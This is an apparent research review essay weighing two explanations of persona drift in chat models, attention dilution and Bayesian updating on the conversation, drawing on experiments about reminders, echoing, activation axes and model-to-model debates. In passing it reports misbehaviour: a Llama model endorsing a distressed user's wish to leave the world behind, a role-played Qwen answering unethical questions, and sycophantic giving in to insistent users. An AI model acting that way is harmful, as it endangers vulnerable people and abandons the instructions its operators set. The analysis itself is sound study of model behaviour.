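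Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a geometric argument. Each token corresponds to a vector, and the vectors of the system prompt span a narrow cone, which contains every sum of them with positive weights. Attention computes sums of this kind. In a simplified transformer, if the matrices applied to these vectors also keep them in the cone, everything the agent writes stays roughly inside it. The user's words can point in other directions and widen the cone. They interpret the plateau as the agent staying inside the cone and the drop as the user widening it.

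This is a weak explanation of the measurements, because the size of the cone doesn't determine the attention weights. A model could put 90% of its attention on the prompt in a wide cone or 1% in a narrow one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't track how tokens are distributed within the cone. One of their results is that random user tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to the whole space once there are somewhat more than $4D$ of them, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. In LLaMA2-70B, $D$ is 8,192, so this takes over 32,768 tokens, eight times as many as the model can read. Another result requires only that the user's words add some new dimensions, which is more realistic, but it is also about the size of the cone.

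### Split-softmax

If the model pays too little attention to the prompt, an obvious remedy is to increase it. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, replaces the share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

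The new weights still sum to 1, and the proportions within the prompt and within the conversation don't change. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The share still falls as the conversation grows, but less steeply.

They compared split-softmax with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods lowered LLaMA2-chat-70B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so a fair comparison has to hold that drop equal. On that basis, split-softmax kept the agent at least as close to its instruction as the alternatives did. It worked best early in the conversation, while repetition worked best later. Guidance did very well in the first round but worse afterwards.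 These comparisons used only five system prompts, in 20 ordered pairs.

The argument so far is that attention to the prompt falls as the conversation grows, which weakens the prompt's influence and causes the model to drift. Li and colleagues call their own finding "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay, and offer the causal claim as a hypothesis. Their evidence for the co-occurrence is also indirect, because they measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and attention in one head of the 7-billion-parameter model, over 12 conversations.

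### Does attention to the prompt have to fall?

If a model spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ tokens of conversation gets a share of $P/(P+t)$. The share for a 100-token prompt therefore falls from 9% to 1% as the conversation grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, an effect called dilution.

But attention may not be spread evenly. If a head scores every prompt token 5 points higher than the rest, each prompt token gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of any other token. The prompt's share is then 94% after 1,000 tokens and 60% after 10,000. The share eventually becomes small, but possibly not within the length of any real conversation.

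*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) shows that the prompt's share of attention can never exceed $P e^{\Delta}/(P+t)$, where $P$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $t$ is the number of tokens after it, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the first three layers of Pythia-160m, a small trained model, the typical gap was 17 to 18. With a gap that large, the bound for a 100-token prompt falls below 100% only after more than two billion tokens.

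So trained models could keep attending to the prompt, but the measurements suggest that they often don't. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Xiang found that attention to the prompt matched the dilution trend on average up to 2,048 tokens, though it oscillated by about 30% around that trend. The first premise is plausible for the few models examined so far, but it isn't mathematically necessary.

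### Attention is not influence

The second premise is harder to defend, because a smaller share of attention doesn't have to mean a smaller effect. Attention weights determine how much of each token's information a head collects, but a token may carry little relevant information, and later layers can amplify or ignore what the head collects. In Mohammadpour and Franke's tiny transformers, for example, a later step restored the strength that averaging in the attention layer had removed.

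Attention weights can also overstate the system prompt's influence. Xiang found that attention sinks, such as the first token, dominated the weights in trained models but carried no information specific to the prompt. Because a system prompt comes at the start of the context, some of the attention measured on it may be attention to these sinks.

Several experiments have compared attention with behaviour. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model received an instruction not to use a certain word. The forbidden word in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model broke the rule and 1.2% when it obeyed, and the words "Do not" got 0.6% in both cases. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted different messages into a model's context. A scrambled message got the most attention but had no effect on behaviour, while the only message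 that had an effect got less attention.

These are correlations, but Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised the attention on function words and punctuation by 16–24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or in the smallest Llama 3.2 model, and in OPT-1.3B losses at longer distances cancelled out small gains at shorter ones. However, they verified the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and function words such as prepositions are a poor substitute for instructions.

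Dangal and Shakya also claim that how quickly attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well models retrieve facts. Their comparison of models doesn't support this, because the models that kept more attention did better. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, which retrieved the right fact in 10% of trials, compared with 90% and 58.5% for Llama, and 82% and 84% for OPT. The results within Llama and OPT support the claim better, since both models retrieved facts more often at longer distances, where attention was lower, although the spacing between facts also changed.

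Xiang's main experiment shows that attention to a prompt has some causal influence. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states were along that text. Since the text was identical, any remaining difference came from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. Attention spread evenly over the context would by itself give $\alpha = 1$. In the deeper layers of trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7, so ten times as much text left 20–28% of the difference.

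To cancel dilution, Xiang then added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens and made the bonus larger as the text got longer. In layer 11 of Pythia-160m, $\alpha$ fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so ten times as much text leaves 56% of the difference instead of 22%. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the text, which left about 30%. This is good evidence that dilution causes much of the fading in this model.

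The fading may not be a mistake. The prompts were ordinary sentences, some differing by a single word, and the text that followed had nothing to do with them. A good predictor should rely less on such a prompt as the text goes on. Forcing the model to keep attending to the prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. An instruction to reply in French is different because it continues to apply.

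### Does lost influence explain the drift?

Even if the prompt loses influence, that alone doesn't explain why the agent adopts the user's instruction. A model that only lost an instruction to speak French should return to its default behaviour, not become joyful because its partner is joyful. The user's words must therefore also influence the agent. A defender of the attention account can fairly reply that attention weights sum to 1, so any weight the prompt loses goes to the conversation. But drift then depends on the relative influence of the prompt and the conversation, and the content of the conversation matters as much as its length.

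Luo and Laban's results are also difficult to explain by length alone. They use "echoing" to mean that one chatbot takes on its partner's role or point of view. When the chatbots had a standard conversation history, human annotators found echoing in 9–82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. When Luo and Laban relabelled the turns in each chatbot's history as SELF or PARTNER, without changing the words or their order, the annotators found no echoing. The relabelling also reduced drift on most of their measures, though often only slightly.

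Changing the labels barely altered the prompt's distance or its share of the context, but it did change how easily the model could tell which lines were its own. The new labels may also have redirected attention, but dilution alone predicts no difference between the two sets of labels.

The success of split-softmax doesn't prove that loss of attention causes drift, because more attention to an instruction can help regardless of the cause. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) treats extra attention as a general way to make a model follow instructions over competing content in its context, whether or not it has forgotten them. If a user's long, joyful messages had led a model prompted to speak French to become joyful instead, more attention to the prompt would still bring it back to French.

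Xiang reports a similar ambiguity. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a moderate attention bonus on the instruction to answer only in French raised the share of outputs written entirely in French from 31% to 94%. But in eight-turn conversations with a larger Qwen model, a bonus that grew with the context did no better than a constant one with the same average. The growing bonus should have done better if the main problem were that attention to the prompt is increasingly diluted as the context grows. A more direct test would reduce attention to the prompt in a short conversation and see whether the same drift appears.

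### Dilution and Bayesian addition

The contrast with Bayesian updating is clearest in log-odds. Suppose a system prompt adds 4 to the log-odds that the model should play Warm instead of Hostile. From even odds, this raises the probability of Warm to 0.98. A long stretch of neutral conversation, equally probable under both personas, adds zero to the log-odds. An exact Bayesian therefore stays at 0.98 whether the conversation lasts 1,000 tokens or 10,000.

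Now suppose that the prompt's contribution shrinks in proportion to its share of the text, from 4 at 1,000 tokens to 0.44 at 10,000. The probability of Warm falls to 0.61, even though nobody has said anything to suggest Hostile. A reader who has forgotten the prompt drifts because the conversation is long, and a Bayesian reader drifts only if it contains contrary evidence. (Eight curt replies that each subtract 0.5 would bring the Bayesian to even odds too.)

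An experiment on drift should therefore include a long conversation that contains no information about the persona. Xiang's shared texts come closest. The trace of the prompt did fade in them, but Xiang measured internal states in small models, not a persona in a chatbot's replies.

A prompt can also keep influencing a model through the text the model has already written. When Xiang let models write freely, a classifier could still identify the language of the original prompt from the output after 512 tokens, with an accuracy of 0.81 in one model and 0.84 in another (chance is 0.5). But when the same text followed each prompt, the trace of the prompt's language in the internal state faded about as fast as that of a one-word change. The model apparently kept writing in French because its earlier text was in French, not because the prompt still influenced it directly. A persona could likewise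 persist through the model's own earlier text after the prompt's direct influence has faded.

Shortening the conversation also tests the dilution explanation, because it increases the prompt's share of the context. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long programming sessions, in which software often replaces earlier text with a shorter version to save space, and found that this did not reliably reset persona drift. Dilution predicts at least some recovery, but the shortened history may still contain the evidence that caused the drift.

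### Reminders

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested when and how to remind a model of its persona. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD describing the school day to a friend. After every four turns, four language models rated 18 symptoms in those turns, for a total score from 0 to 54.

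Some conversations had no reminder. In others, the student model received either a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in its system prompt or the entire persona description again. It received these reminders either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far from its first value. In a final condition, another model compared the current ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

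| Message | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

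The last column compares how fast the scores fell after turn 8, when the messages could begin to have an effect. Every message slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Waiting for signs of drift gave no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. The 87% probably overstates how well the method works, because the specific instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that determined the score. The judges also saw only the latest four turns, so a student who had already described losing their homework and moved on would seem to have fewer symptoms.

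The short reminder contained no description of the persona, so it could help only if the model could still find the description in its system prompt. The model therefore still had access to the persona, although it may have given it too little weight. Leins and colleagues suggest that drift may be partly a failure to act out a persona in a particular situation, not only a failure to retain it.

If repeating the prompt restores the persona, the model could have drifted either because it forgot the prompt or because it updated on the conversation. If the prompt's contribution has shrunk from 4 to 0.44 in log-odds, a fresh copy of the prompt that contributes 4 raises the probability of the persona from 0.61 to 0.99. If the original contribution is still 4 but out-of-character replies have cancelled it, the same copy raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.98. An exact repetition adds no new description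 of the persona, but a Bayesian can reasonably respond to it because it is evidence that the instruction still applies.

The timing of the effect doesn't separate the two explanations either. Each message was visible to the model for only one reply. With fixed timing, the average score rose by 0.8 over intervals with a full-persona message and fell by 5.2 over those without one. Once the message disappeared, forgetting would resume, but a model doing Bayesian inference would also lose a piece of evidence. In *ContextEcho*, a single exchange of about 78 tokens moved all 23 models tested back towards the default assistant's manner, and this result is equally ambiguous.

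A reminder of the persona after a long neutral conversation would be a more useful test. It should help if the model has drifted because its attention to the prompt has faded. If drift comes only from contrary evidence, a neutral conversation should not cause any, so the reminder should have nothing to correct.

### When the system prompt disappears

A model can also revert to its default identity because the prompt is gone. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul, based on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check for tasks, the agent answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else.

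A software fault caused the failure. The program included Paul's persona in the system prompt only when a session began. On later turns, the model received the conversation history and the underlying software's general instructions, without the persona. The obvious suspicion was that the repetitive messages had gradually displaced the persona, but when the persona stayed in the system prompt, Fraile Navarro could not reproduce the failure in 46 attempts, even by replaying the original conversation word for word.

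Fraile Navarro then compared sessions with and without the fault:

| Persona in system prompt | Heartbeat exchanges | Sessions with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 |
| On the first turn only | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| On the first turn only | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| On the first turn only | 7 | 7 of 10 |
| On the first turn only | 15 | 10 of 10 |

More repetition did not make failure more likely, although gradual dilution would predict that it should. Restoring the persona to the system prompt brought Paul back in all ten sessions that tested this. Having the persona in the system prompt evidently mattered a great deal, but it had been deleted, so the result is little evidence about what happens when a prompt stays in the context and the conversation grows. The experiments also used only one model and short sessions.

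A test of only tone or helpfulness would have missed the change, because some agents resumed a normal conversation after the user objected that they were talking to Paul. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 such agents answered primarily as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 whose system prompt still contained the persona.

Losing the prompt did not always lead to failure. When a conversation with a person replaced the heartbeat exchange and included many details of the persona, the agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions, even though the persona was no longer in its system prompt. The heartbeat exchanges contained little that identified the speaker as Paul, so the result depended on the information in the remaining conversation about who was speaking.

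## Persona drift explained as updating on the conversation

If a model infers its character from the context, a long conversation can change that character even when the model retains its whole system prompt. Suppose a reserved assistant talks for twenty turns with a user who keeps pressing it to describe its inner life, and its answers become a little less guarded each time. The context now contains many answers that a reserved assistant would be unlikely to give. On this explanation, the model drifts because it updates on the evidence in the conversation, and enough of that evidence can outweigh the system prompt.

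### Forgetting and updating compared

Suppose a system prompt puts the log-odds of the intended persona, against some rival, at 4, and that they would be 0 without the prompt. A model that forgets might lose 10% of its log-odds every turn. A model that updates might read every turn as mild evidence for the rival and add −0.26, which multiplies the odds by 0.77. After $t$ turns,

$$L_t^{\text{forget}} = 4 \times 0.9^t, \qquad L_t^{\text{update}} = 4 - 0.26\,t$$

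| Turns | Forgetting: log-odds | Forgetting: probability | Updating: log-odds | Updating: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.91 | 2.7 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.62 | −1.2 | 0.23 |

The forgetting and updating models give nearly the same predictions for the first ten turns, and the experiment behind the attention explanation stopped after eight rounds. They separate later because forgetting only moves the language model toward its default, while updating can move it past the default until the rival persona is more likely. If the default log-odds are $d$ instead of 0, the forgetting curve becomes $d + (4-d) \times 0.9^t$.

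A persona can drift because the prompt loses influence or because the model updates on the conversation. Either explanation fits a model that was told to play a pirate and ends up as the ordinary assistant. But the prompt losing influence isn't enough to explain a model that ends up with a persona it would never have had without a prompt.

Real conversations don't supply the same evidence every turn, which makes the shape of a drift curve a weak test. It is more informative to change the conversation and see whether the drift changes:

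| Change to the conversation | If the model forgets the prompt | If the model updates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with neutral text of equal length | Same drift | No drift |
| Shuffle the turns | Same drift | Same drift, unless the order is itself evidence |
| Replace the model's out-of-character replies with neutral ones of equal length | Same drift | Less drift |
| Delete those replies | Less drift, because the context is shorter | Less drift |
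| Assign the same words to the other speaker | Same drift | Different drift |

Shuffling can't distinguish between the two simple models. It becomes useful if the model also gives less weight to earlier parts of the conversation, because contrary evidence then has more effect when it comes last. Deletion alone is also ambiguous, so it needs to be compared with the equal-length version.

### Drift without a system prompt

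*The Assistant Axis* studied drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by measuring how close their internal activations were to those of the default Assistant. The researchers wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the activations over the replies in which the model actually played the role, and did the same for the model behaving normally. They defined the Assistant Axis as the normal average minus the average over all roles. When they pushed activations away from the Assistant end, the models became more willing to claim to be someone else, so the axis affects which character appears.

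Three frontier models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The target models stayed close to the Assistant persona in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. These conversations had no system prompt, so forgetting one can't explain the drift.

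The content of the user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, explaining 53–77% of the variation. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and accusations that it was still hedging moved them away.

The same messages explained only 10% of the variation in how far a reply moved from the previous one. This fits poorly with a simple version of the updating account, in which each message adds its evidence to a running total and so should help to predict the change as well as the position. The model's manner seems to depend more on the latest message. But users mostly stayed on one subject, so a message also indicates what kind of conversation it came from. And a reply's position is an average over its words, so a poetic answer may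 score as unlike the Assistant simply because it is poetic.

In one case, the direction of drift did change with the type of request. The researchers told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, which moved it far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. Forgetting the opening instruction would also return Qwen to its default, but would not explain why the direction changed with the type of question.

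### Drift in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* found drift in coding, where *The Assistant Axis* had found little. It used 57 real working sessions from 29 people with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points it copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. Another model scored the reply from 0, for a committed personal opinion, to 3, for a typical assistant's disclaimer. Drift is the score after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure, minus the score after the real session.

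In the main comparison, 23 models read parts of the same 9,643-step Claude Code session. On five questions about coding, 17 of them drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no drift (−0.05). On factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap. Even questions like "Who are you?" had an average gap of only 0.09 in the six models with a breakdown in the paper. The models still identified themselves correctly but spoke more freely about their preferences.

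The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. *The Assistant Axis* recorded activations while a model was answering coding questions, and *ContextEcho* scored what a model said when someone changed the subject. When *ContextEcho* pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the Assistant end of the axis, the model's score fell slightly instead of recovering. *ContextEcho*'s longer sessions are a less likely reason, because the drift often started almost at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25.

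#### Filler, shuffling and compaction

A larger experiment, mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, added further controls. The model's replies scored 0.20 points higher after filler than after a real session. A shuffled session differed from the original by 0.018 points and an unrelated real session by 0.013, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. So the drift depends on real content, but very little on which session the content came from or its order. Sessions from Claude Code caused about twice as much drift as sessions from Codex, which suggests the model picks up something from the style of the earlier replies.

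However, Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 points higher with no earlier text than after a real session. By subtraction, the filler alone lowered the score by about 0.48, more than twice the effect of replacing filler with real content. This larger drop could be an effect of length, as forgetting would predict, but it could also come from the content of the filler. The filler has the turn structure of a conversation, so it shows an assistant writing mock Latin, which may be reasonable evidence that the speaker isn't the usual assistant. A dull but coherent conversation of the same length would be a better control.

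The 0.20 figure is also sensitive to the choice of judge. Across five judge models, Sonnet 5's average drift relative to filler ranged from −0.12 to +0.17. The evidence is stronger for models that drift more. Every judge found more drift in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-32B drifted in all 57 sessions, by 0.47 on average. Newer models vary just as widely. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

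After the early jump, drift levelled off and then declined a little, unlike either of the two curves above. Most measurements used a fixed-length window, so later questions did not follow more text than earlier ones, but the scores were equally flat when the researchers supplied whole sessions. A jump followed by a plateau would make sense if the model were mainly inferring what kind of conversation it is in, since a few lines are enough to establish that.

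Compaction, the shortening of earlier text to save space, changed the drift by an average of −0.03 across 169 compactions. This seems to be evidence against dilution. In the main session, though, the researchers took their second measurement 100 steps after each compaction. Sonnet 4.6 drifted within the first 25 steps of that session, so it could have recovered after a compaction and drifted again before the second measurement.

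### Replacing the model's own replies

The cleanest test of length measured task performance. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks whose requirements arrived over several turns, which often lowers performance. They then replayed the user's messages with each earlier model reply replaced by "Acknowledged." Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

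In a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.069 with short replacements and by 0.068 with long ones. The harm must have come from the content of the original replies, because if it had come from their length, the short replacements should have helped more.

Some replies affected the result much more than others. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with a single complete prompt, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. That figure overstates the effect, since each conversation had several chances to improve and rerunning a model can improve its answer by luck. A control on Qwen3-14B still found a gain beyond that from rerunning alone.

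Nobody seems to have run this test on a persona, which is different from a wrong assumption in turn 2 of a programming task. But style appears to spread in a similar way. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that errors, invented facts and stylistic quirks can pass from a model's earlier replies into later ones. Replacing all the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries largely preserved the quality of the answers while using about an eighth of the context. Because the summaries both saved space and removed content, this result alone can't show which of the two mattered.

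### Whose words count as evidence

Luo and Laban eliminated echoing by relabelling turns, which comes close to the attribution test in the table. The relabelling affected drift most in the emotions that GPT-4o-mini reported in character, where the average fell by 0.75 standard deviations. This supports a specific version of the updating explanation, in which the model mistakes evidence about its partner for evidence about itself.

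In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. Depending on the model and the setting, an agent slipped into its partner's role ("echoing") in 5–70% of conversations, typically after seven or more turns. The rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (32.7%) as at high effort (32.9%). An explicit instruction to represent only the customer reduced echoing but did not eliminate it.

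Echoing is ambiguous evidence for updating because customer agents did it more often than seller agents. A hotel's booking agent is helpful and offers options, much like a chatbot's default persona, so a customer agent that starts to talk like the hotel may be forgetting its instructions and returning to that default. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly suggest that training emphasises the business side of such exchanges. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for sellers who begin to talk like customers, so those cases are better evidence for updating.

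Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attribution inside the model in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to general questions, then applied it during conversations. In one conversation, an AI system discusses its own consciousness. At the start, the classifier rated "No" as the true answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" After several turns it rated "Yes" as true, while its ratings for general science questions hardly changed.

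The reversal is significant because a fading signal would shrink towards zero, not change sign. Three variations also suggest that the model was following the role it seemed to be playing:

- A script that another model had written had much the same effect as a conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies.
- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the ratings switched back and forth with the speaker.
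- A science fiction story that the assistant had told at the user's request, about a conscious model with the same name, had a much weaker effect.

The story also appeared in the assistant's turn and was about a conscious machine, so its effect was probably weaker because it was openly presented as fiction. Gemma seems to adapt more to a role the assistant has apparently been playing than to similar ideas in a story the assistant has told. The switching also shows that Gemma can hold different estimates for two speakers in one context. These results come from a few conversations and concern the truth of particular claims, not a whole persona. Lampinen and colleagues also did not establish that the activations they measured cause the model's answers.

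### Conversations between models

If persona drift were only forgetting, a model should end up at the same default whoever it talks to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* compared 20-turn debates between copies of one model with debates between different models, on 20 controversial topics. Copies of the same model tended to finish in a region of their own, which the researchers call an attractor. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend and when the researchers repeated debates with different random seeds.

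To measure the partner's influence, the researchers turned each final reply into a vector. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be where models A and B finish when each debates itself, and $m_A$ where A finishes when it debates B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

This measure is 0 if A does not move towards B's usual endpoint and 1 if it moves the whole distance in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Over all pairs, the two debaters finished 23.6% closer together than their separate endpoints would suggest. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more.

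Pure forgetting would produce a pull of zero, so a positive value is evidence against it. A positive value is weaker evidence that the persona changed, because people who disagree still answer each other's points, and a reply to a remark about the conversation is usually another one. Switching the partner halfway through would help test for a change, because if GPT-4.1 nano had taken on some of Claude Haiku's character, it should keep it for a while with the new partner.

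### When is the updating reasonable?

A model that updates on the conversation can still misread the evidence, for example by counting the user's words as its own. In the Warm and Hostile example, a curt line from the assistant cuts the odds of Warm to a third, which subtracts 1.10 from the log-odds. A curt line from the user is much weaker evidence about the assistant. If users are curt 50% of the time with a Warm assistant and 60% of the time with a Hostile one, each curt line subtracts only 0.18. If the log-odds start at 4, four curt lines from the user should leave the probability of Warm at 0.96, but a model that mistook those lines for its own would lower it to 0.40.

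Even 0.18 may be too much. A user's reaction is informative mainly because it reflects how the assistant has behaved, and the model can read its own replies directly, so "you're being cold" adds little. The user's message does determine what reply is suitable. An assistant that speaks more gently to someone in distress is the same character in a different situation, and scoring the change as drift is a mistake. But in one test conversation in *The Assistant Axis*, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, which is not a suitable reply from a helpful assistant on any reasonable reading of the user's distress.

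Repetition is another source of error. A user's fifth accusation that the model is hedging adds hardly any evidence to the first four. The same problem arises with the model's own replies, because later ones partly copy earlier ones.

The martingale property gives a sharper test for the model's own replies. If a model starts out equally likely to be Warm or Hostile, its first reply has a 0.6 chance of raising the probability of Warm to 0.67 and a 0.4 chance of lowering it to 0.25, so the average stays at 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. The model's own replies can push a single conversation in either direction, but they shouldn't shift the average across conversations.

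*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes a case in which a model's persona apparently drifted in a predictable direction. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. A Bayesian who began 98% sure of being the ordinary Assistant could not expect to become convinced of being a mystic 90% of the time. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns the other's enthusiasm in a slightly stronger form, and the repetition is counted as new evidence. More innocent explanations are also possible, such as that two polite assistants with nothing to do eventually talk this way without any change in character.

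The size of the update matters too. Sonnet 4.5's gap of 0.68 after one step of a coding session looks too large, since the opening of a session gives almost no evidence about whether the assistant has favourite languages. An experimenter could test this by showing the model the same transcript with the speakers renamed Person 1 and Person 2, asking what Person 2 is like, and comparing that estimate with the change in the model's own behaviour. If the model's own persona moves much further than its estimate of Person 2, the update is too large even by the model's own assessment of the evidence.

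A more basic objection to treating drift as good inference is that predicting what a speaker will say differs from following an instruction to play a character. For a base model that continues a document, an out-of-character line is evidence about what comes next, because authors are usually consistent. If a chatbot breaks the character its system prompt assigned in turn 6, it has made a mistake, and the instruction is still just as valid in turn 7. Exact updating on what the speaker will say next can therefore produce the wrong behaviour in a model that is supposed to play the assigned character. Only evidence that the instruction itself has changed should much affect which character the model plays.

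### Both processes at once

Forgetting and updating can easily happen together. If a model loses 10% of its log-odds every turn and also adds −0.26, then

$$L_t = 0.9\,L_{t-1} - 0.26 = -2.6 + 6.6 \times 0.9^t$$

The log-odds start at 4 and fall faster than under either process alone, reaching −0.3 after ten turns and −1.8 after twenty, then level off near −2.6. So the model drifts past its default, but not indefinitely. *ContextEcho* cites a 2025 study by Dongre and colleagues, *Drift no more?*, which found that drift settled into an equilibrium within 8–10 turns. But a reader who allows for changepoints also never becomes completely sure of the speaker, so a plateau doesn't prove forgetting.

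Adding neutral turns after the drift would help to separate updating from forgetting. Ten neutral turns would bring the mixed model back from −1.8 to −0.6, because it forgets the contrary evidence too, whereas a model that only updates would stay where it was. Running neutral turns from the start gives the rate of forgetting, and the difference between neutral and real conversations then gives the amount of updating.

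Different parts of the context may lose influence at different rates. In *ContextEcho*, a short exchange stating that the assistant has no aesthetic preferences kept Sonnet 5's score near the maximum for up to 100 further assistant messages, while a reminder of the session's original goal lost its effect over the same distance. Dilution alone would have weakened both effects. The statement about preferences answers the test questions almost directly, so the model may only have needed to retrieve it.

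Leins and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may compound a model's loss of its original persona. Sycophancy can look like updating, because the model moves towards the user's view in both cases, but a sycophantic model would do so even without evidence. If training has made the default Assistant too agreeable, a model that gives in to an insistent user after twenty turns might still be playing the same Assistant.
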